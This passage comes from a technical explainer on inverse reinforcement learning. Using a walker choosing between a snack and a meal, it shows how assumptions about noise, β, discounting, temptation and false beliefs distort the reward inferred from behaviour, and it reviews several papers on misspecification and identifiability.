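Fitting the model means finding the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. In the path version, with deterministic transitions and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the average log-likelihood is

$$\nabla_w = \beta\left(\mu_E - \mathbb{E}_w[\mu]\right)$$

where $\mu_E$ holds the demonstrator's average feature counts and $\mathbb{E}_w[\mu]$ the counts that the model expects under weights $w$. The subgradient in *Maximum Margin Planning* has the same shape, but it compares the demonstration with a single path. Here, the learner compares it with an average over all paths, weighted by how probable the model makes them. The fit is complete when the two sets of counts match.

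For the walker who takes the meal eight times in ten, they match when the model also gives the meal a probability of 0.8. This requires

$$\beta d = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Six meals in ten would give $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The learner therefore uses the frequencies, which a majority vote with linear slack discards.

The data determine only the product of β and the lead. Since the walker's true lead is 3.69, their β must be about 0.38. A learner that assumes a β of 1 infers a lead of 1.39, and one that assumes 0.1 infers 13.9, but all three combinations predict the same behaviour. The data therefore can't distinguish a very rational walker who slightly prefers the meal from an erratic one who strongly prefers it. Ghosal and colleagues note that researchers have often left β out, which sets it to 1, or given it one fixed value for every kind of data. Estimating β together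 with the reward requires further assumptions or data.

Even with β known, a single lead isn't enough to determine two rewards. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero has the same effect as the penalty on large weights in margin methods, and produces the same inferred dislike of the snack.

If the walker takes the meal every time, a larger βd always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. A prior keeps the estimate finite but then largely determines it. With a normal prior on βd, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 1.63 if the walker takes the meal ten times out of ten, and 3.36 if the walker takes it a hundred times out of a hundred. With a standard deviation of 3, ten out of ten is enough to give 3.28.

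The model does better than the hinge loss on the walker who takes the meal on 40 per cent of evenings and the snack and the clearing on 30 per cent each. The hinge loss gave all three paths the same value. The model's fitted probabilities equal the observed frequencies, so it ranks the meal first, with a βd of $\ln(4/3)$, or 0.29, over each alternative. But the learner still concludes that the snack is worth no more than an empty clearing, because this walker chooses them equally often.

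Under this model, mistakes provide information. If the diner who favours the fish occasionally orders something else, and picks lamb twice as often as soup, we can infer that she prefers lamb to soup and, if β is known, by how much. Even unlimited data from one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this ambiguity to potential shaping and to rewards in unreachable states. They note that their framework does not cover a demonstrator who never errs, because the randomness is what makes the rest of the reward identifiable.

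A Bayesian learner keeps the whole posterior instead of a single best fit, so it can report how uncertain it is. This is expensive, because computing the likelihood of each candidate reward normally means solving the planning problem again. Bajgar and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by learning a distribution over $Q^*$ and then working backwards, which takes one step:

$$R(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

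Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on 100 random grids of 64 cells, with five demonstrations of at most five steps in each grid. The learner's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of cells, as they should if it is well calibrated. For an earlier fast method, the figure was only 52 per cent. But they gave the learner the same β that had generated the demonstrations, so this calibration is a best case.

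### Where the margin loss comes in

Margin methods and noise models can look like rival theories of the demonstrator, but one is a limit of the other. Take the negative log-likelihood of a single observed action and divide it by β:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log P(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_b \exp(\beta Q(s,b)) - Q(s,a) \;\longrightarrow\; \max_b Q(s,b)-Q(s,a) \quad\text{as } \beta\to\infty$$

With $k$ actions, the smoothed maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most $\ln(k)/\beta$, so the gap vanishes as β grows. This leaves the best available value minus the value of the observed action, which is the margin loss on action values with the margin set to zero. For the walker's true rewards, the loss on each kind of evening is as follows.

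| β | Loss when the walker takes the meal | Loss when the walker takes the snack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 8.95 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 3.71 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 3.69 |
| Limit | 0 | 3.69 |

In the limit, a meal evening costs nothing and a snack evening costs exactly the walker's regret.

Likewise, the loss for whole paths tends to the shortfall that slack covers in *Maximum Margin Planning* when the margin is zero. Adding the loss $L(y)$ to each path's score before taking the exponential restores the margin. Villin and colleagues minimise a smoothed loss of this kind, the soft optimal value minus the demonstrator's value, after removing the parts of the reward that a given environment cannot reveal.

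Assuming optimality therefore amounts to assuming an infinite β. For eight meals in ten, the learned lead is 1.39/β, so a learner that assumes a β of 100 infers a lead of 0.014. As β grows, the lead shrinks towards zero. When the walker slips, zero is also the only lead that satisfies the hard constraints if they have no margin.

A finite β also helps to reject trivial rewards, as the margin does, when the demonstrator never slips. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every zero-margin constraint, but it gives each of the walker's choices a probability of only one half. If the walker chooses the meal ten times out of ten, those choices are about a thousand times less probable under the zero reward than under one that strongly favours the meal.

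### What the model assumes about mistakes

For any positive β, the demonstrator is more likely to take the best action in a state than to make any particular mistake, though it may take the best action less than half the time if there are many alternatives. A walker who prefers the meal but takes the snack every evening therefore does not fit the model at any positive β.

In the model, the demonstrator also makes serious errors less often than minor ones. Levine and colleagues describe the demonstrator as more deterministic when the stakes are high and more random when the options are about equally good. The error rate depends only on the difference in value, so adding 100 to the value of both paths would not change it.

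Not all random errors behave this way. Suppose the walker daydreams on two evenings in ten whatever the stakes, and now also faces a second fork, between the meal and an empty clearing. The lead of the meal is 3.69 at the first fork and 7.29 at the second, so a Boltzmann-rational walker with a β of 0.38 would end up in the clearing on only 6 per cent of evenings. The daydreamer goes there on 20 per cent. A learner that fits both forks needs

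$$\beta(0.729m-0.9s)=\ln 4 \quad\text{and}\quad \beta(0.729m)=\ln 4$$

which forces $s=0$. It concludes that the walker does not care for snacks at all, although the walker's errors are random and the meal is the most frequent choice at both forks.

The likelihood also multiplies the probabilities of separate choices, which treats errors as independent given the state and the reward. Suppose the learner is comparing two rewards, one that favours the meal by 3.69 and one that favours the snack by the same amount. With a β of 0.38, each snack evening multiplies the odds in favour of the snack by 4. If the walker is exhausted for a week and takes the snack every evening, the learner treats the choices as seven independent pieces of evidence and multiplies the odds by 16,384. If a single bout of exhaustion caused all seven choices, a factor nearer 4 would be more reasonable.

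Of these assumptions, the link between errors and stakes has the best support from human choices. People tend to contradict themselves more when two options are close in value, though this does not establish the exact exponential form. The assumption that the best action is always the most likely is false in general, because people regularly make choices they admit are bad for them, through lack of willpower or foresight. Treating errors as independent is mostly a convenience, since tiredness and distraction carry over from one choice to the next.

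A single β for each person is also doubtful. Ghosal and colleagues note that demonstrating a task can be much harder than saying which of two attempts is better, so the same person may be erratic at one and reliable at the other. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) separates two sources of error within a demonstration by applying the Boltzmann idea to both the choice of plan and the movements that carry it out. For example, a person who picks a sensible order for putting utensils in a pot may still move clumsily.

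In one system, a vision-language model proposes short programs that describe what the person intended, and a planner scores how rational the demonstration would be under each program. The system beat baselines that lacked this scoring by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. The comparison is between whole systems, so it does not show how much the noise model contributed.

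### What a wrong β costs

With plenty of data and nothing else to fix the scale of the reward, a wrong β does little damage. Villin and colleagues show that, in the maximum-entropy version, a demonstrator whose true coefficient is $\beta_E$ behaves exactly like one with the learner's assumed coefficient β and a reward multiplied by $\beta_E/\beta$. A learner that assumes a β of 1 for the walker could at best recover rewards of 1.5 and 3.8 in place of 4 and 10. These still rank the paths correctly, and a planner that takes the best path would choose correctly, even after somebody moves the meal.

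The rescaling matters if the planner uses the assumed β to decide how randomly to act. Villin and colleagues measure success this way, counting the entropy bonus as part of the value. By that measure, the demonstrator's own suboptimality is at most

$$\left(\frac{\beta_E}{\beta}-1\right)^{2}\times C$$

where $C$ depends on the reward and on how sensitive behaviour is to it. The learner inherits this loss, up to a constant factor, and no number of demonstrations removes it. Small errors in either direction cost about the same. Assuming a β that is 10 per cent too high makes the squared term 0.008, and 10 per cent too low makes it 0.012.

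The guarantee covers only very small errors in β. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments (a β of 20 and paths of 100 steps), it requires the true and rescaled reward vectors to differ by no more than about five millionths, although each can have a length of up to 1. The experiments all use the correct β. The result shows what kind of error a wrong β produces, but gives little idea of how large an error is tolerable in practice.

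A wrong β does more harm when something else, such as a prior, fixes the scale of the rewards. Suppose the learner initially thinks it equally likely that the meal's reward exceeds the snack's by 3.69, the true gap, or by 0.1, and rules out any other gap. It then sees the demonstrator choose the meal eight times and the snack twice.

| Assumed β | Odds after ten evenings |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 to 1 for the true lead |
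| 0.38 (correct) | 6.1 to 1 for the true lead |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 for the lead of 0.1 |

If the learner assumes a β that is too low, it learns more slowly but still favours the true reward. If the assumed β is too high, the learner favours the wrong reward, because a walker that rational would almost never take the snack under the true reward. More data in the same proportions strengthens this error. After a hundred evenings, the learner that assumes a β of 1 favours the wrong reward by more than 18,000 to 1.

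Ghosal and colleagues identified this asymmetry in 2022. They proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls at least as fast as $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where Δ is the value the person lost. As β goes to infinity, the learner rules out every reward under which the observed choice was not optimal, so it assumes an optimal demonstrator, as margin methods do.

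They also claim that if the person is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes, so a low β does no harm in that case. This is not true in general. For a walker who always takes the meal, rewards of 8 and 20 make the choices more probable than the true rewards of 4 and 10 do, at any positive β. The proof compares different choices under the true reward, but it needs to compare different rewards for the same choice.

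Their simulations support the practical advice anyway. In small grid worlds, they compared a learner that fixed β at 1 with one that first estimated β from 20 responses to known rewards. Each learner then received five responses to an unknown reward. When the simulated person was very erratic, the learner with the estimated β did much better than the one with the fixed β, and about as well as one given the true value. Setting β too high harmed learning more than setting it too low.

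β also affected which kind of feedback was most useful. Choices between two trajectories taught the learner more than demonstrations when β was low, and demonstrations were better when it was high. A learner that picks its own questions can therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback if it has the wrong β.

Bajgar and colleagues repeated the test for their own method in 2026. They chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and trained the learner with every combination of true and assumed value. Each combination used 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less rational than it really was. With more data, the effect was less simple, but slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality still appeared safer than overestimating it.

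The test compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action, but did not measure how much reward the learner's policy would lose. It also used a fixed prior on the reward in each cell, so the learner could not fully compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. Its demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational by design. The evidence for assuming a slightly low β therefore applies most directly when demonstrations are few, the prior fixes the reward's scale, and the demonstrator's errors follow the Boltzmann model.

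## How short-sightedness, inconsistency and false beliefs distort the inferred reward

Slack works when the demonstrator is usually right, and the Boltzmann model works when they take the best action more often than any other. People who plan badly, give in to temptation or believe something false can violate both conditions, because their errors are systematic. A learner that assumes optimality, with or without noise, then interprets these errors as preferences.

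### A mistake made every evening

Suppose the walker at the fork looks only two steps ahead. He sees the snack, worth 3.6, but not the meal, so he takes the snack every evening. With a margin of 1, the learner requires

$$0.9s - 0.729m \geq 1$$

The smallest weights that satisfy this are about 0.67 for the snack and −0.54 for the meal, so the learned reward penalizes the meal even though this walker likes it more than anything else on offer. The weights inferred from the walker who always took the meal had the same sizes but opposite signs.

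Adding noise doesn't change the result. Suppose the walker is also Boltzmann-rational about the little he can see, with a β of 0.385, so he takes the snack on eight evenings in ten. The meal's inferred lead is −1 with linear slack and −0.6 with squared slack. The Boltzmann fit requires a βd of −ln 4, or −1.39, so even a learner given his β infers that the snack leads by 3.6.

More evenings make the learner more confident in this answer. The standard error of the fitted βd is about 0.79 after ten evenings, so the learner can't yet rule out that the walker prefers the meal. After a thousand, it is about 0.08, and the learner can nearly rule that out. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong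 about what they value.

Watching the walker in other situations helps, but less than one might expect. The table shows what he does at four forks and what a learner that assumes he acts optimally must infer.

| Steps to snack | Steps to meal | Walker takes | Learner requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | snack | s ≥ 0.81m |
| 1 | 1 | meal | s ≤ m |
| 1 | 2 | meal | s ≤ 0.9m |
| 2 | 3 | snack | s ≥ 0.9m |

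A snack worth 0.85 of a meal satisfies the top three rows. An observer who has seen only those forks therefore has a varied and consistent record, but estimates the snack's relative worth at more than twice the true figure of 0.4. The last row conflicts with the row above it if the learner requires any margin, because the walker will wait one extra step for the meal in one case and not in the other.

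### Temptation on the road

A person can also look far enough ahead and still not stick to a plan. Psychologists often describe this with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is a positive constant. The weight drops steeply over the first few steps and then levels off. In Evans and colleagues' example, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, the same person changes their mind and takes the $100.

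The walker shows this when the snack is on the road to the meal, one step from the start, and the meal is two steps beyond it. The walker can eat only one of them, and $k$ is 2. At the start, the snack is worth 4/3, or 1.33, and the meal 10/7, or 1.43, so the walker sets out for the meal. At the snack, the snack is worth 4 and the meal 10/5, or 2, so the walker eats the snack.

The learner assumes exponential discounting, which can't produce this reversal. Each step of waiting multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, so moving closer to both foods leaves the ratio of their values unchanged. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes from earlier work that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

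Their example is a gym. Joining costs 1, and exercising one step later costs 16 and brings a benefit of 30 a step after that. If a delay of t steps discounts value by 1/(1+t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 from home, so joining seems worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home seems better. A resolute agent keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive agent doesn't foresee the change of mind, so it joins and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees it and never joins.

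A naive walker sets out for the meal and ends up with the snack every evening. From this, a learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 infers that the snack is worth at least 0.81 of the meal, as it did from the walker who couldn't see far enough. A sophisticated walker might take another road that avoids the snack. If the meal were worth 13, this walker would take such a road even if it were one step longer, because from the start the meal would be worth 13/9, or 1.44, and the snack only 1.33. The learner could then explain the extra step only by inferring that the walker likes the longer road or dislikes something on the shorter one.

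Even if the learner knows exactly how the walker discounts, a version of potential shaping still leaves the reward ambiguous. Suppose the original fork also has a bonus of 2.5 for the first step onto the far path and a penalty of 7.5 for the second. The hyperbolic walker behaves as before, because he gives the next step a weight of one third, which shrinks the penalty to 2.5 and cancels the bonus. But a planner that discounts at 0.9 reduces the penalty only to 6.75, so the far path's value falls from 7.29 to 3.04 and the snack becomes the better choice.

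Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in nearly every environment in which each episode ends. The result holds for noisy versions of all three kinds of agent. Unless the agent's discount for the next step equals γ, some second reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. The proof allows rewards on individual steps, as the example does. A designer who knows that only the snack and the meal carry reward can rule out the bonus and the charge, so such prior knowledge can remove much of the ambiguity.

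### Sensible plans on a wrong map

Some people plan well but act on false beliefs. Suppose the walker can reach the meal directly in three steps, or in five by a road that passes a noodle shop. The walker would like noodles and takes the longer road, believing the shop is open. It is closed, so the walker goes on to the meal.

A learner that assumes the walker knew about the closure has to infer a reward that makes the longer road optimal. If the meal's reward is 10, the meal is worth 7.29 by the direct road and 5.90 by the longer one, so something on the longer road has to make up the difference of 1.39. If that extra reward is on the street outside the shop, two steps from the start, it has to be at least 1.71. A robot that planned with it would lead the walker past the closed shop every evening.

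A walker who remembers the closure makes this mistake once, and slack can absorb it. Other false beliefs last because the person never sees the evidence against them. Someone who thinks the far path is flooded takes the snack every evening and never finds out that the path is dry. His record is identical to that of the short-sighted walker, who looks two steps ahead, so the learner gives the meal the same −0.54. Telling him that the path is dry would send him to the meal, but it would not help the short-sighted walker, who has no false belief to correct.

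People can also be persistently wrong about how the world responds to their actions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites studies in which people underestimated the effect of inertia on moving objects and overestimated their control over chance events.

### Donuts, noodles and human judges

Evans and colleagues tried to avoid these errors by writing the biases into the model of the demonstrator and inferring them together with the preferences. Their agent chooses with Boltzmann noise, but the value it assigns to an action depends on a delay $d$, the number of steps by which the agent imagines that action to lie in the future:

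$$P(a\mid s,d)\propto \exp\left(\beta\, U_d(s,a)\right), \qquad U_d(s,a)=\frac{u(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\left[U_{d+1}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $u$ is the immediate reward and $a'$ is the action the agent expects to take next. When the agent acts, $d$ is zero. A naive agent predicts its next action with $d+1$, as if it will weigh rewards later just as it does now. A sophisticated agent predicts its next action with $d = 0$, which is how it will actually choose. The agent also has beliefs about which restaurants are open and updates them by Bayes' rule when it sees a restaurant.

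The learner starts with uniform priors over the agent's rewards, beliefs, $k$, β and type (naive, sophisticated or without hyperbolic discounting). It then computes the probability of each combination given the agent's path through a small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting when the agent is near the store but disappointing afterwards.

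In one episode, the agent takes the shortest route towards the cafe but stops at a donut store on the way. Another branch of the store was closer to the starting point, so this route is inefficient whether the agent prefers donuts or the cafe. The learner infers that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, it must value the cafe more than a donut, or it wouldn't have set out that way, but not by enough to resist the donut when it passed the store.

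In a second episode, the agent reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut store and passes the noodle shop, which is closed. The agent may be avoiding temptation, or it may have expected the noodle shop to be open. The path is evidence that the agent likes noodles if the learner's prior is that the agent probably believes the shop is open, but it is no evidence about noodles if the prior is the opposite.

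The inferred preference differs most clearly from a majority vote when the agent chooses donuts twice and the cafe once over three episodes. A learner without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the visit to the cafe as noise. The full learner gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, and this probability rises if the prior makes high noise less likely.

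There was no true preference to check these answers against, so Evans and colleagues compared them with the judgements of people who saw the same paths. In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations, and giving in to temptation or avoiding it scored highest. These people had already seen the agent choose the cafe twice, which made temptation an easy explanation to think of. In the second, 71 people who had not seen those earlier choices wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and their three most common explanations for each path matched the learner's top three.

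In the third experiment, 54 per cent of 50 people thought that the agent who chose donuts twice preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 points, although one would expect about 14 for a yes-or-no answer from 50 people. With either margin, the result is compatible with an even split. It still shows that many people don't simply count choices when they judge what somebody wants. It is weaker evidence that the learner was right, since the judges may share the same mistaken assumptions. Evans and colleagues also call for a better standard than human opinion.

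### Whether a nearly right model is near enough

Any model of the demonstrator will be somewhat wrong, so in practice it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues first prove that a small error in the learner's model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, such as steering angles, any recorded data and any tolerance, however small, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The demonstrator favours the recorded actions more than the model predicts, but only within intervals so narrow that its overall behaviour barely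 changes. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice. The construction also wouldn't work at the walker's fork, where there are only two actions and any shift large enough to mislead the learner would noticeably change how often each is taken.

Their second result is more encouraging. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the demonstrator's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the learner's model of it. Then

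$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\right)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts the demonstrator when it is given the true reward. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards, by at least a fixed amount, as the reward parameters change.

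The learner picks the parameters that fit best. With plenty of data, the true parameters fit worse than these by at most the divergence. If the fit also worsens at a guaranteed rate with distance from the learner's parameters, the true parameters must be close to them.

Hong and colleagues show that for short-sightedness, the divergence is at most proportional to the gap between the demonstrator's discount factor and the one the learner assumes. They conclude that a better human model steadily improves the learned reward. Strictly, a better model only lowers the upper bound on the error, so the error itself could still rise for a while as the model improves.

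The upper bound on the error can also be too high to be useful. Suppose the learner knows that the snack is worth 4, assumes a β of 1 and has to place the meal's reward between 0 and 10. For the walker who always takes the snack, the formula gives a bound of about 590 on the squared error, when the largest possible is 100. The learner does make the largest possible error, since it gives the meal a reward of 0. Strong log-concavity doesn't hold for this walker, because the walker's choice is the same whatever the meal is worth. If both rewards are unknown, the condition fails for the Boltzmann model too, because raising them together in the right proportion leaves every probability at the fork unchanged.

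The experiments used three small grid worlds, where a demonstrator could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal worth 3. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping, and others discounted future rewards too steeply. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the model of the demonstrator, without sudden jumps, which is consistent with the encouraging result.

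Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings, then moved the learner's model of the players step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model changed. But each step moved the model straight towards the correct description of the players, which a modeller who doesn't know that description can't arrange. The reward also had only one unknown number, which left few ways for the inference to go wrong.

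They found the same pattern for simulated players who were still learning the game. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) have since studied two such demonstrators theoretically: a learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, and one whose behaviour approaches a Boltzmann-rational policy. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that none is possible for others. Both kinds of demonstrator improve with time, so the results don't extend to someone who never stops taking the snack.

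### A discount factor that is wrong by a hundredth

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues, partly because they measure error differently. They object that the distance between parameters is a poor guide to whether a reward is safe to use, since two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure compares how two rewards rank all policies. It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

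They prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, the learner is not guaranteed an error below 0.5 by this measure. The same is true if the learner is wrong at all about where the demonstrator thinks actions lead. Both results cover all three standard models of the demonstrator. But a wrong β does no harm by this measure, since it only rescales the reward.

The reason is again potential shaping. Suppose the walker discounts at 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9. Suppose we take any reward that fits the walker's choices, subtract 360 from the first step onto the far path and add 400 to the second. At 0.9 the changes cancel, so the new reward fits just as well. At 0.89 they lower the far path's value by 4, which is more than its advantage over the snack, so the snack becomes the better choice.

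The second reward in the example is far-fetched. It includes steps worth −360 and 400 in a world where the best meal is worth 10, and these values must be even more extreme when the two discount factors are closer together. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, and that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true reward stays among them.

Small errors do stay small at the fork under a suitable restriction. Suppose only the two foods carry reward, and the learner is given β, the snack's reward of 4 and unlimited data. It assumes a discount of 0.9 throughout. The true reward of the meal is 10.

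| Walker's discount | Meal's lead for the walker | Inferred reward of the meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.69 | 10.0 |
| 0.89 | 3.49 | 9.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.92 | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 4.6 |

An error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the estimate by less than 3 per cent, but a gradual change in the estimate can abruptly switch the robot's decision. A robot that plans with these rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 heads for the meal in the first four rows and for the snack in the last, where it loses the full 3.69.

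So the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A nearly correct model of the demonstrator can be good enough when the reward depends on a few known features and its scale is fixed. But if the reward can take any form, as with a large neural network, the data alone don't prevent the kind of distortion that Skalse and Abate describe, and the outcome depends on which of the rewards that fit the data the training method favours.

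Skalse and Abate also prove that even a tiny error in the observed behaviour can make inference fail under models such as the Boltzmann one. For example, a walker who barely prefers the meal and one who barely prefers the snack both choose almost evenly, so a small error in the frequencies can reverse the inferred ranking. Their measure counts this as a complete failure because it ignores the scale of the reward, but a walker who hardly cares which food he gets loses very little.

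Skalse and Abate give a simpler test in their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which asked when a wrong model still leads to the right optimal policies. For the Boltzmann model, according to the summary by Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), the demonstrator must take optimal actions most frequently. A daydreamer who strays two evenings in ten meets this condition, even though his errors don't follow the model's exponential formula. The condition rules out a walker who takes the snack eight times in ten, even if his errors follow the formula exactly given what he can see.

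### When a bias reveals more than good planning

A biased demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than an unbiased one. Suppose the learner knows that the meal is worth 10 and that the snack is worth either 2 or 6. A walker who discounts at 0.9 takes the meal in both cases, so watching him reveals nothing about the snack's value. A walker who discounts at 0.6 values the meal at 2.16 from the fork, and the snack at 1.2 or 3.6. He takes the meal if the snack is worth 2 and the snack if it is worth 6, so a learner that knows his discount factor can work out the snack's value by watching him choose once.

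*Human irrationality* tested this idea by simulating eight departures from perfect planning, including noise, short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting, optimism and loss aversion. It used exact Bayesian inference on 20 random decision processes, each with 64 possible rewards. When the learner had the correct model of the bias and 30 recorded steps, every bias except loss aversion revealed more about the reward than perfect planning did at one or more strengths. Many other strengths revealed less, especially the extreme ones. For example, the walker who looks two steps ahead reveals nothing about the meal, however well the learner understands him.

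A driving simulation gave the same result. The driver had to merge into traffic and had one of four equally likely rewards, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. Before seeing any driving, the learner had a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386 (lower is better). After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, its loss was 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing. After watching one who planned only three steps ahead, its loss was 0.690, about the same as if it had narrowed the four rewards down to two. The long-sighted driver merged in much the same way under every reward, while the short-sighted one drove off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough.

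These gains depend on the learner having the right model. When it instead treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. This may be partly because the researchers assumed a β of 10, since a lower β would have made the learner less confident in its wrong conclusions.

Often the learner needed to assume only the right kind of bias, not its exact strength. It did better than the Boltzmann learner even when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, steep discounting, for a demonstrator who planned a fixed number of steps ahead. For example, when the walker who looks two steps ahead chooses snacks, a learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 infers that a meal is worth at most 1.23 snacks to him. A learner that assumes 0.6 is also wrong about how he plans, but its upper bound is 2.78 snacks, which allows for the true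 value of 2.5.

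## Why behaviour alone cannot separate rationality from reward

A learner that knows how its demonstrator errs can often recover the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner cannot infer both the errors and the reward from behaviour without some assumption from outside the data. They also argue that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate the two.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

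Their learner knows the environment and the demonstrator's whole policy $\dot\pi$, so it can already predict what the demonstrator would do in every situation and would learn nothing from watching further. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ with values between −1 and 1 are compatible if $p(R)=\dot\pi$. The learner has to pick the right pair from all the compatible ones.

For every policy π and every reward $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. One example is the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Therefore, even complete knowledge of the policy doesn't rule out any reward.

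A planner that ignores the reward is an odd model of a person, but the problem doesn't depend on that one planner. Suppose there are $N$ candidate rewards and the demonstrator can take the near path or the far one. A planner assigns a path to each reward, so there are $2^N$ planners, and for any given reward exactly half of them choose the near path. The probability of a policy given a reward is

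$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

If all planners are equally likely, the likelihood of the near path is one half for every reward, so seeing the demonstrator take it doesn't change the learner's beliefs about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the likelihood is undefined without $P(p)$, the prior over planners. They connect this to David Hume's claim that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

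At least four explanations fit a walker who takes the snack every evening.

| Walker | Snack | Meal | How he chooses | Better food for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational snack-lover | 10 | 4 | Takes the more valuable path | Snack |
| Short-sighted meal-lover | 4 | 10 | Looks only two steps ahead | Meal |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the near path by rote | Neither |
| Anti-rational snack-hater | −10 | −4 | Takes the less valuable path | Meal |

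Most people would rightly dismiss the snack-hater at once, based on what they know about people. His record of snacks can't rule him out, because it is the same as everyone else's in the table.

### Why more environments don't settle it

An optimal demonstrator also leaves the reward ambiguous, but the ambiguity is milder. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide this ambiguity into two kinds. The first, representational ambiguity, is harmless and comes from rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it. They remove it by making every reward run from 0 to 1, so that the walker's snack is worth 0.4 and the meal 1.

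Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards that differ in substance explain the behaviour in one environment equally well. Another environment may separate them, so Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the demonstrator. Each environment adds a set of linear constraints, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy all of them. If the learner can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough to recover the reward, up to its units. A constant reward satisfies the constraints in every environment, so Amin and Singh do not require the learner to recognise when the demonstrator's true reward is constant.

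A few well-chosen experiments can be enough to measure an optimal walker's rewards. Suppose he can choose between a certain snack and a gamble that gives him the meal with probability $q$ and otherwise nothing, both one step away. If the meal is worth 10 and the snack 4, he should gamble whenever $10q$ is more than 4. An observer who doesn't know these values but sees him accept a $q$ of 0.5 and refuse 0.25 can tell that the snack is worth between a quarter and a half of a meal, and each further offer can halve that range. Ten offers are enough to find the snack's worth to within a thousandth of a meal.

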